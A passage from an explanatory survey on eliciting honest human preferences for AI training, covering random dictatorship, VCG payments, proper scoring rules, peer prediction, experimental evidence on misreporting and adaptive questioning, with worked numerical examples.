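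The menu condition identifies strategyproof rules but doesn't show how to build them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a complete list as a long-standing open problem even for simple lotteries. They do give one large family, which they call voting by issues. For each question, the system uses each person's weights to predict which of two replies they would choose, then counts those choices as votes. An extra vote for a reply must never make it less likely to be chosen, and a reply that gets every vote must win. Majority rule meets both requirements. A false vote can only hurt the voter on that question and has no effect on the others, so nobody gains by lying. Exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't help either, because only its direction counts.

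This works because each question has only two possible replies and a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each question. But a chatbot can reply to a prompt in many ways, and with as few as three candidate replies, people may again gain by ranking them falsely, as Gibbard's theorems imply.

### What a random dictator costs

One rule in this family is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random, with odds fixed in advance, and follows their preferences. A developer could train a separate model for each person and choose one at random, but Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one model can have the same average effect on everyone's utility. If 70 of 100 people prefer the cautious reply to the only question, a model that gives it 70% of the time matches a draw with equal odds. If all 100 agree, the model can only approach the draw's result, because its fitted probabilities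 never quite reach 100%.

They calculated how much welfare this rule would lose on the four sets of real choices mentioned earlier. Welfare here is the gain over a coin flip, and the loss is the share of the best possible gain that the lottery fails to achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the larger and smaller camps, so 0.66 means a split of about 83% to 17%.

| Choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Held-out choices predicted |
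|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The lottery loses more total welfare where people disagree more, because it follows the minority more often. A majority vote on each question would avoid this loss wherever both camps feel equally strongly. The lottery does spread welfare most evenly when people's choices are consistent. But on the chatbot data, it left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin flip would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

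The figures depend on how well the fitted weights describe people. On trolley problems, the weights predicted only 60.1% of the choices not used to fit them, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. Allowing for more complicated preferences clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, and it barely changed the welfare results there. The calculations also assume the recorded choices were honest, so they measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses but not how much lying it would prevent.

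### Is ordinary RLHF already strategyproof?

When labels are free of noise, ordinary RLHF can match a random dictatorship, so labelers never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation. Both results are correct because they describe different labels and methods.

A labeler who always chooses the reply she prefers can lie about which one that is, but she can't exaggerate, since her labels already favor it 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry labels that Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, a labeler can exaggerate by up to 27 percentage points if the gap in utility is 1, but by only 5 if it is 3 and less than 1 if it is 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF approaches a random dictatorship exponentially fast as labelers become more decisive. At any fixed level of noise, though, a labeler always gains a little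 more by exaggerating further, so she has no best answer.

The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined also count how strongly each labeler claims to feel, which is how Ana got her way. A vote that counts only which direction each labeler prefers would have ignored the strength of her claim.

The match with a random dictatorship also requires each labeler's share of the labels to be the same on every question. If the shares vary by topic, the result is still a vote on each question, but some people's votes count for more on some topics than on others. The match also fails when developers optimize hard for the highest-scoring reply, because Dana could then gain by misreporting even with perfectly consistent labels.

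### Weighting people by their accuracy

If someone can check the answers later, a system can give more influence to people who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app that asks drivers how likely it is that a route is congested. The app combines their answers to fine-tune a language model, and road sensors later reveal the truth. After each round, the app updates every driver's weight:

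new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α sets how fast the weights change. Suppose a driver believes there is a 60% chance of congestion. She expects to lose the least weight by reporting 0.6, because her expected squared error is then 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, compared with 0.28 if she reports 0.8 and 0.40 if she reports 1.

Whether the rule removes the incentive to misreport depends on its exact formula. Hao and Duan describe a cruder scheme that gives an answer a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same driver would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported her true belief of 0.6, but 0.6 if she reported 0.8. They also proved that Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially as errors add up, gives some workers a reason to exaggerate.

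Hao and Duan measured performance by regret, the app's total squared error minus that of the worker who turned out to be most accurate. With N workers and T rounds, their rule's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers, this limit is about 60 after 500 rounds and 600 after 50,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.12 to 0.012. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

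The median removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but it can do much worse by this standard because it never gives more weight to workers who have been accurate. Suppose one of three workers is always right and the other two always answer 0.5. The median is then 0.5 every time, with a squared error of 0.25, so regret reaches 250 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T.

All of this needs a truth to compare the answers with. Hao and Duan's rule tolerates occasional sensor errors, but they point out that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Tastes have none even in principle, since no sensor reading could show that Dana should have wanted 5 instead of 7. Substituting the majority's answer for the truth makes matters worse because it rewards people for agreeing with the majority. Hao and Duan proved that a common way of estimating workers' reliability from their agreement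 with each other has this flaw. A developer could still use accuracy to weight labelers' judgments about whether a stated dose is correct, but not about whether a warning is too long.

The rule also assumes that workers want weight or payment and don't care how the app behaves. Someone who wants less traffic on her own street may falsely report congestion there even if doing so slightly reduces the weight her answers get.

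### Learning from people's own work

People have less reason to mislead a system that learns by watching them do something they care about. An assistance game models an AI system that tries to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people with conflicting preferences. Each person first does some work and benefits from it. The system watches, infers what they want, and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs.

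A person's total payoff is β times the value of their own work plus the value to them of what the machine does afterwards. If β is close to zero, the work is just a vote, and Gibbard's theorems apply. In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a large enough β makes honesty the best choice under any rule, an arrangement they call collegial.

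Suppose Dana can write patient notes in three styles, which she values at 3, 2 and 0, and β is 4. If she writes in her second-favorite style to mislead the assistant, she loses 4 × (3 − 2) = 4. The most she could gain from the assistant's behavior is 3, so she writes in her favorite style. If she valued the top two styles at 3 and 2.9, she would lose only 0.4 by misleading the assistant, and β would have to exceed 30 to guarantee honesty.

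A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people who choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. Suppose Dana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice gives her 0.4. If voting for an option means doing it and β is 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and the false vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. Across all valuations that sum to 1, the share for which the best vote depends on what others do falls from a third to a ninth.

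Lying is easy when it carries no such penalty. Fickinger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that quickly finds the most misleading behavior for a common method of learning from demonstrations, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. In the earlier study's simulated grid world, a strategic person had no reason to mislead a machine that also served someone with similar goals, but she had a reason when their goals conflicted.

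The condition on β is hard to meet for widely used AI systems. Fickinger and colleagues note that a person's own work matters less the more often the machine acts afterwards. If an assistant watches Dana write 20 notes and then writes 20,000 in the style it learned, her own notes are only about a thousandth of the total. The condition is even harder to meet for paid labelers, since they usually don't use the replies they choose.

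Fickinger and colleagues apply their idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. But people at work also hide harmless preferences that their employer dislikes. In the formal model, a person's own preferences discourage them from lying, whereas an employer's disapproval pushes everyone towards what the employer wants.

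Honest choices also reveal too little about which options would be good compromises. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option is best for the pair, but neither would choose it for themselves. To find such compromises, Fickinger and colleagues proposed a procedure that rewards people only for choices they haven't made before, so that they move on to their next-best options. With M options, the best possible welfare can still be up to about √(M log M) times what the procedure achieves.

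### What each rule assumes and costs

| Rule | What honesty depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median on a scale | Single-peaked preferences | Ignores strength of feeling |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Independent features and plenty of comparisons | Can override a minority that cares more |
| Majority vote on each question | Two replies per question, with utilities that add up | Can override a minority that cares more |
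| Random dictatorship | Odds fixed in advance | 16% to 42% of the possible gain in four datasets |
| Weighting by accuracy | A truth someone can check, and workers who want only weight or pay | Of no use for tastes |
| Learning from people's work | Own work that matters far more than the machine's later actions | Reveals favorites but not compromises |

A random dictatorship needs the fewest assumptions, but it gives up a lot of welfare even when people disagree in fairly ordinary ways. The other rules can do better in the right setting. For example, the median suits the clinic's dial, and a traffic app can check its answers. None of these rules suits a general-purpose chatbot well, because its replies involve trade-offs between features, most of its questions have no checkable answer, and its labelers rarely use the replies themselves.

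The median and the voting rules also depend on counting each person once. If Dana opened two extra accounts and entered an honest 7 from each, the clinic would have 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and the median would rise from 5 to 6. Tay's pranksters posted a great many extreme messages, and Fickinger and colleagues address how extreme such messages are but not how many there are.

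## Can payments make truthful answers pay?

The median keeps Dana honest by limiting how far an exaggerated report can move the result. A payment rule instead lets her report have its full effect and charges her for that effect. This suits people like Dana, who want a particular kind of assistant and would exaggerate to get it. For contractors who mainly want to finish the batch, the developer has to make careful, honest work pay better than guessing.

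### Charging people for the harm they do to others

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, each respondent pays the amount by which their report makes everyone else worse off. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out the idea in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah share an assistant at their clinic, and it comes in three versions. Each person states what each version is worth to them in dollars a month, and the clinic picks the version with the highest total.

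| | Brief | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Eli | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Farah | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total** | **50** | **80** | **65** |

The balanced version wins. To work out Eli's charge, the clinic removes his numbers and chooses again. Dana and Farah together value the cautious version at 65 and the balanced one at 50, so without Eli the clinic would choose the cautious one. His report lowers their combined value by 15, so he pays 15. Removing Dana's or Farah's numbers leaves the balanced version in first place, so neither pays anything.

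If Dana claims that the cautious version is worth 65 to her, it wins by 85 to 80. Eli and Farah together then get 20 instead of the 60 they would have had from the balanced version, so Dana pays the difference of 40. She actually values the cautious version at 45, so she is left with 5 after the payment. If she had answered honestly, she would have had 20 and paid nothing.

In general, Dana ends up with her true value for the chosen version, plus the others' reported values for it, minus the most the others could have had without her. She can't affect the last amount, so she wants the clinic to pick the version with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values. The clinic picks that version if she tells the truth. This holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof. Gibbard's theorems don't rule it out because they assume people may have any preferences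 over outcomes, whereas here everyone would rather pay less and can put a dollar value on each version.

Unlike a majority vote, VCG payments reflect how strongly people feel, but they measure this by willingness to pay. A low-income student may badly need the college chatbot to mention the Pell Grant and still be unable to offer as much as richer classmates who find the subject slightly tedious.

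The clinic also can't give Eli's 15 dollars to Dana and Farah. If it did, Dana could claim the cautious version was worth 59. The balanced version would still win, by 80 to 79, but Eli's charge would rise from 15 to 29, and Dana would get a share of the increase.

Groups can gain more from lying than individuals can. Suppose Dana and Farah each claim that the cautious version is worth 200. It would win even if the clinic ignored either one of their claims, so neither pays. Dana gets 45 instead of 20, and Farah gets 20 instead of 30. If Dana privately gives Farah 15, both are better off than if they had told the truth, but the true total falls from 80 to 65. If Dana can open a second account, she doesn't need Farah, because two accounts that each claim 200 would also get her the cautious version for free.

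### Payments in model training

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as the hospitals in a city, and splits the cost between them. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximizes the groups' total reported reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The company rescales each group's scores, for example so that the highest is 1, to stop a group from inflating them all. But Sun and colleagues proved that a group can still always gain by understating its score for the reply it likes least, if that score is above zero and the group's scores are not all equal.

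Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about replies a and b, and the starting model gives each reply half the time. The first group's true scores are 1 for reply a and 0.5 for reply b. The second group reports 0.3 for reply a and 1 for reply b. With a common drift penalty, the trained model picks each reply with probability proportional to exp(total score).

| | First group honest (1, 0.5) | First group lies (1, 0) |
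|---|---|---|
| Chance of reply a | 45% | 57% |
| True value to the first group | 0.725 | 0.787 |
| Payment | 0.030 | 0.123 |
| **Value minus payment** | **0.695** | **0.664** |

Without payments, the first group gains 0.062 from the lie. With payments, it pays an amount equal to the harm to the second group, including any change in the drift penalty, compared with a model trained without the first group. The lie raises this payment by 0.093, more than the group gains, so lying leaves it worse off.

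Sun and colleagues proved that, under such payments, a group does best by reporting both its scores and its size truthfully. The proof requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF. They also showed that, for common drift penalties, any other payment rule with this property can change a group's payment only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect, such as a flat fee.

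The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, to test two ways a group could lie. It could overstate its size, or it could shift its reported scores away from the other group's. In one game, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In the second game, the groups disagreed about whether summaries should score higher on quality or on faithfulness to the source. Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but its payment rose with the size of the lie, and the group was best off being honest in every case. The groups were reward models with simulated reports, so the tests confirm that lying would benefit a group if there were no charges, but they don't show whether people would stop lying if charged.

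Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because each group's charge requires training another model without that group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, which adds almost no computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the company may have to pay some groups instead of charging them.

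Labelers who state probabilities can exaggerate too. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) gives an example where one labeler puts 60% on the first of two answers and all the others put 20% on it. The rule for combining their probabilities takes the lowest one anyone gave each answer, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the first answer gets a third. If the lone labeler claims 87% instead of 60%, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 0.13, and the first answer gets the 60% that labeler wanted.

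The paper's remedy is a VCG charge based on how far the result moves from the other labelers' opinions. The charge makes honesty the best choice if labelers' dissatisfaction matches the formula's measure of distance. The paper suggests that a government could collect such charges as taxes or a large AI company could impose them on labelers. A company could also pay every labeler a flat fee minus the charge, since a fee that doesn't depend on the answers doesn't change the incentive.

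Many people can't state a dollar value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from comparisons. In the paper's main example, a grid operator pays households to adjust their heating or cooling when electricity is short. Each household compares pairs of adjustments, and the operator fits a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each adjustment bothers it. The operator then picks the cheapest combination of adjustments and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. Because the estimates are imperfect, a household may still gain a little by lying, but the limit on this gain halves when the operator asks four times as many questions.

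In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues had one household answer as if its costs were higher or lower than they were. They compared VCG with a simpler rule that pays each household its own estimated cost. The true cost parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Shift in reported cost | Largest gain when paid own estimated cost | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
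| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Households clearly gain from exaggerating under the simpler rule but gain almost nothing from it under VCG. However, comparisons show how strong a preference is relative to the noise in someone's answers, not its value in dollars. Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator already knows how noisy each household's answers are. A household that answered twice as decisively as the operator assumed would seem to have twice its real costs.

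VCG payments also do little to reward effort. In a group of 500, most people's reports don't change the result, so most people pay nothing whether they think carefully or guess.

### Paying for forecasts that someone can check

Suppose a contractor states the probability that the dose in a chatbot's reply is correct, and a pharmacist later checks the dose. A scoring rule sets the contractor's pay based on her stated probability and the pharmacist's finding. The rule is proper if she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she believes.

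The quadratic rule, which uses squared error as the navigation app did, is a common choice. In one version, the contractor gets a chance to win a prize. If she states a probability q, her chance is 1 − (1 − q)² if the dose is correct and 1 − q² if it is wrong. Suppose she believes there is an 80% chance that it is correct. If she says 80%, her overall chance of winning is

0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 84%

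If she believes 80% but says 70%, her chance of winning the prize is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 83%, and if she says 100%, it is 80%. For any true belief p, reporting q instead reduces her chance by (q − p)², so her chance is highest when she reports p. Paying with a chance of a prize instead of money also keeps the rule proper for people who dislike risk, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize. Developers can use similar rules to score forecasts by AI agents.

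The penalty for a small lie is very small, however. Being off by ten percentage points costs her a single percentage point.

### Paying for agreement when nobody can check

Nobody can objectively verify whether a reply is tactful, so peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers relate to other labelers' answers. The simplest version pays two labelers whenever they agree, but then they can earn the maximum by always clicking the same button. A labeler with an unusual opinion would also expect to earn less by stating it.

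In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment rule under which labelers earn nothing by always clicking the same button. The rule rewards two labelers for giving the same answer on the same reply and penalizes them for giving the same answer on different replies. Suppose 20% of replies contain an insult, and careful labelers always spot it. Two careful labelers always agree on the same reply, but on two different replies their answers match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. They therefore earn an average of 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 units per question. If both always click "no insult", their answers always match in both cases, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends this approach to questions with more than two answers. Under its Correlated Agreement mechanism, honesty earns more than any strategy that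 ignores the question, and no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) pays better.

The example also indicates how large the payments must be. If the time a labeler spends reading a reply carefully is worth 40 cents, a unit must be worth at least $1.25, because 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.40. Otherwise she would do better to click at random.

Correlated Agreement requires questions that are alike, and comparisons are not. A labeler who prefers reply a to reply b, and reply b to reply c, will probably also prefer a to c. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turned this regularity into a payment rule. Suppose Ana compares replies a and b. The rule looks up two other labelers who each compared one of these replies with a third reply, c:

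1. Ben compared c with b.
2. Cleo compared c with a.
3. Ana earns a bonus if she and Ben both preferred the first reply in their pair, or both preferred the second.
4. She pays a penalty of the same size if her answer matches Cleo's in this way.

If Ana prefers a to b, that is some evidence that a is good and b is bad. Reply c is therefore more likely to beat b than to beat a, so Ana's honest answer is more likely to match Ben's than Cleo's. Suppose it matches Ben's 60% of the time and Cleo's 40%. With a $2 bonus for matching Ben and a $2 penalty for matching Cleo, Ana earns an average of 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 40 cents if she answers honestly and loses an average of 40 cents if she lies. If everyone always picks the first reply, the bonus and penalty cancel out.

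Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a dataset in which 249 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned for a hundred randomly drawn comparisons. Over 75% had positive average pay with their real preferences, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. A person who answered at random while the others were honest also tended to earn less. But nobody in the dataset had been paid under the rule. To avoid large differences in taste, they had also selected people of the same sex and similar age and background, although the rule still worked when they relaxed the selection.

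Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, can reward unpopular opinions. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of labelers call a reply condescending, but everyone predicted 30%. Those labelers each score log(40/30) = 0.29, and the 60% who disagree score log(60/70) = −0.15. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

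Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the reply condescending will expect that view to be more common than the average respondent predicts, so she expects to score well by reporting it. Chen and colleagues credit Prelec's method as the first form of peer prediction in which the truthful equilibrium pays the most, but they note that it requires complicated reports. A labeler would have to predict her colleagues' answers every time she compared two replies.

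### How agreement payments fail

All of these methods make honesty the best choice only if the other labelers are honest too, so they are incentive compatible but not strategyproof. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, labelers who all reported the opposite of what they thought would earn the same as honest ones. They would have to coordinate in an unusual way to do this, and a developer could detect it with a few questions that have obvious answers.

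Labelers would be more tempted to agree on a shortcut, because it can pay more than judging the replies. Suppose two labelers both pick whichever reply is longer, and the longer reply appears first half the time. They agree on every shared question and on half of the unrelated ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units per question. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the same rule would have paid them only about 0.23. Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a labeler who doesn't form a judgment learns nothing about the question, but such a labeler can still see which reply is longer. Labelers could coordinate this way without talking if each guessed that the others would choose by length.

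The rule can also reward dishonest answers when people's tastes really differ. Chen and colleagues describe phone buyers who want either the latest technology or something stable and cheap. If the rule compares an enthusiast's answer with those of two cautious buyers, her honest answer may match the one that triggers the penalty more often than the one that earns the bonus. She would then earn more by pretending to like the cheap phone. The rule therefore works better for judgments on which most people would roughly agree, such as whether a summary is clear, than for political questions or Dana's taste for warnings.

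A labeler may also care about something besides her pay. In Ana's example, changing an honest answer to a false one costs her 80 cents on average, so she will lie if a false answer is worth more than that to her. Chen and colleagues assume that labelers care only about their pay. If an activist or a rival company valued a false answer at $10, the developer would need payments more than twelve times as large to deter the lie, and it would have to offer them to everyone, since it wouldn't know who had an outside interest.

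Even labelers who care only about money may not maximize their average score. A platform might pay a bonus only to those who score above a cutoff, and a dishonest strategy with a lower average but more variable scores could clear a high cutoff more often. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for a method under which honesty gives the best chance of clearing the cutoff, wherever it is set. They found that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions. Turning the score into a lottery, so that a score of 0.7 becomes a 70% chance of the full bonus, is one remedy, but luck then often hides the difference between careful and careless work. Their own method achieves the goal for questions with two possible answers, and in their tests it preserved more of that difference than the alternatives did.

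These arguments also assume that labelers can work out which strategy is best. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) assumes, more realistically, that they learn from experience. It proves that, on questions with two answers, certain kinds of trial-and-error learning lead everyone to answer honestly under Correlated Agreement.

A payment scheme for RLHF has to reward both effort and honesty. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers who choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly what they find. They want a scheme that rules out equilibria in which nobody looks at the replies, makes truthful reporting a best choice when others are truthful, and rewards effort. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, but still "hope to prove" that it has all three properties.

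### Do people tell the truth when it pays?

A proof that honesty pays is of little use if respondents don't believe or understand it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the quadratic rule with the prize lottery on students in Pittsburgh. They told the students the exact chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, with $8 as the prize. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could tell when a student misreported it. They ran several versions of the experiment, each with about 60 students.

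In one version of the experiment, students learned that honesty maximized their chance of winning and also saw the chances that each possible report would give them. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported an error rate above 40% in such conditions and found that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports were biased towards 50%. When the researchers left out the numbers, students made far fewer false reports, and the bias disappeared. In another version of the experiment, students started out as honest as those who saw no numbers, but became less honest as feedback after each round revealed the incentives.

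A student who knows that red has a 99% chance, and reports it, is almost certain to win if the urn is red but has only a 2% chance if it is blue. Reporting 89% instead slightly reduces her overall chance of winning, but it looks attractive because it raises her chance to 21% if the urn is blue and lowers it by only about one percentage point if the urn is red. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the lean towards 50%, but many reports were still false. Danz and colleagues also offered students the same lotteries without asking about beliefs, and a large majority failed to pick the one with the best chance of winning. A *Replication Report* on the study reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias.

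Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Without the numbers, they reproduced the original findings that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the gap. Both findings disappeared when they included the numbers.

Students playing for $8 may not try very hard, but people also misreport when their careers are at stake. Many countries assign students to schools or jobs by deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and a computer applies to the first choice, moving down the list after each rejection. Programs keep their best applicants so far and drop them only if better ones apply. Being rejected by a first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chances anywhere else, so an honest list is always best.

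In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied this system in Israel, where it assigns graduate students to psychology programs. Some programs offered the same place with or without funding, and applicants could rank the two separately. Funding was prestigious and came with no conditions, so almost nobody could have preferred to go without it. Yet applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one on 137 (19.5%) of the 704 lists where this mistake could show up. The organizers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was best. Applicants whom no program would accept were twice as likely as others to make the mistake.

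These data wouldn't show other misreports, so the true rate could be higher. Hassidim and colleagues also cite a survey by the economist Alex Rees-Jones of 579 American medical students who had gone through a similar match. Of these, 17% admitted that their list didn't reflect their true preferences, but only 5% gave strategy as the reason. The rest mentioned reasons such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. Some of them may have understood "true preference" in an unusual way.

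Expecting to lose seems to be one cause of misreporting. Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Shengwu Li in which people ranked prizes and then received the highest-ranked one left when their turn came. Nearly 30% of the rankings were false, and the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after a signal that they would go last as after a signal that they would go first. A later review, *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), linked misreporting in several countries to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition. Misreporting need not always be a mistake. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin argue in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that some people may leave out an option they are unlikely to get in order to avoid disappointment.

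Larger or more certain payments may not help either. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, ran three experiments with over 3,800 participants. In the first, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell a card of known value. The computer then drew a random price and bought the card at that price if it was at least what they had asked. Asking the card's true value is the best strategy, because someone who asks $3 for a card worth $2 misses the chance to sell it for $2.50. This argument covers a single sale and can fail if early answers affect later questions. Some participants were paid for every round and others for only one, and payment was certain, left to chance or hypothetical. The card's value and the range of random prices affected how often and how badly participants misreported, but these differences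 in payment did not.

### Making honesty easier to see

In 2017, Li proposed a stricter standard than strategyproofness. A rule is obviously strategyproof if, whenever someone could first lie, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding your true value is always best. This is VCG with a single item, since the winner pays what the item was worth to the runner-up. But a bidder who values the item at $20 may think that bidding $25 would improve her chances at no cost, and she has to imagine several possible rival bids to see how it could lose her money. If the price instead rises on a screen until only one bidder remains, she can see that staying in beyond $20 can only lose her money. Li found that people made fewer mistakes in the rising-price auction, and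 also when they chose prizes in turn instead of submitting a ranked list.

Drichoutis and colleagues' second experiment suggests that there are other ways to reduce mistakes. Participants misreported less when a second-price auction replaced the random price, even though a sealed-bid auction of this kind is not obviously strategyproof. The researchers concluded that designers should focus more on how they present the choice than on refining the incentives.

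Some rules can't meet Li's standard. Hassidim and colleagues cite a proof that no procedure can make deferred acceptance obviously strategyproof in general. A developer could instead follow Danz and colleagues' results and tell respondents that honesty is best without giving them the numbers, but respondents would then have to trust the developer that this is true.

The clinic could make Dana's decision easier by showing her prices. Given what Eli and Farah reported, the brief version would cost her $10, the balanced one nothing and the cautious one $40. She would only have to pick the version she wanted most at those prices, which would be the balanced one. But each person's prices depend on the other two people's reports, so only the last person to answer could see them.

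## What changes when each question depends on earlier answers?

Adaptive elicitation means choosing each question based on earlier answers, which lets the system skip questions whose answers it can already predict. Suppose an assistant has to find Dana's ideal setting on a dial with 1,000 positions. Trying the positions in order may take hundreds of questions. If the assistant instead asks whether she wants a setting above 500, then asks about 250 or 750 depending on her answer, and continues this way, each question halves the remaining range and ten questions are enough.

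Current methods use probabilities instead of simple halving. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. DOSE starts with a model of how people choose, for example between a sure payment and a gamble, and assigns a probability to each possible degree of risk aversion. After every answer, the computer updates these probabilities and picks the question that should be most informative. In simulations, DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods, and in a survey of 2,000 Americans it was also faster.

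Adaptive questioning also gives respondents a new reason to lie. If some questions are worth more to them than others, a false early answer can lead to better questions later.

### A lie that buys cheaper bets

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) demonstrates this with a common type of economic experiment, the convex-budget design. A participant, Gus, divides a budget between two bets. One pays out if, say, it rains tomorrow, and the other if it stays dry. The experimenter wants to know how likely Gus thinks each outcome is.

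In the first round, bets on rain and on dry weather cost the same, and Gus can afford $20 on either. The experimenter infers that he thinks the outcome he bets on is likelier. To find out how much likelier, she makes whichever bet he chose twice as expensive as the other in the second round. His budget then buys $15 on that bet or $30 on the other. A coin flip decides which round she pays.

Suppose Gus thinks there is a 70% chance of dry weather.

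| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $20 on dry, worth $14 | $15 on dry, worth $10.50 | $12.25 |
| Lies in round 1 | $20 on rain, worth $6 | $30 on dry, worth $21 | $13.50 |

The lie costs Gus $8 in the first round and gains him $10.50 in the second. It also misleads the experimenter, who would conclude from his two choices that he puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%, when he actually puts it at 30%.

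Write a1 and a2 for the probabilities Gus gives to rain and dry weather, and count $20 as 1. He expects (7/8)a2 from honesty and (1/2)(a1 + (3/2)a2) from lying, so lying pays more if a1/a2 is above 1/4. Echenique and Prasad state the result for ratios between 1/4 and 1/2, but the upper limit only keeps the arithmetic simple. Above 1/2, an honest Gus would take the $30 bet on rain in the second round, and lying would still pay more as long as he thought dry weather was more likely than rain. He therefore gains by lying if he puts the chance of dry weather between 50% and 80%. If he puts it higher, he loses more by giving up the good bet in the first round than he gains in the second. If the experimenter paid only for the second round, Gus would gain by lying however sure he was of dry weather.

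None of this would happen if the experimenter set both rounds' prices in advance. Gus would then do best by choosing the better bet each time, but she would learn less from his second choice.

### Correcting for a predictable lie

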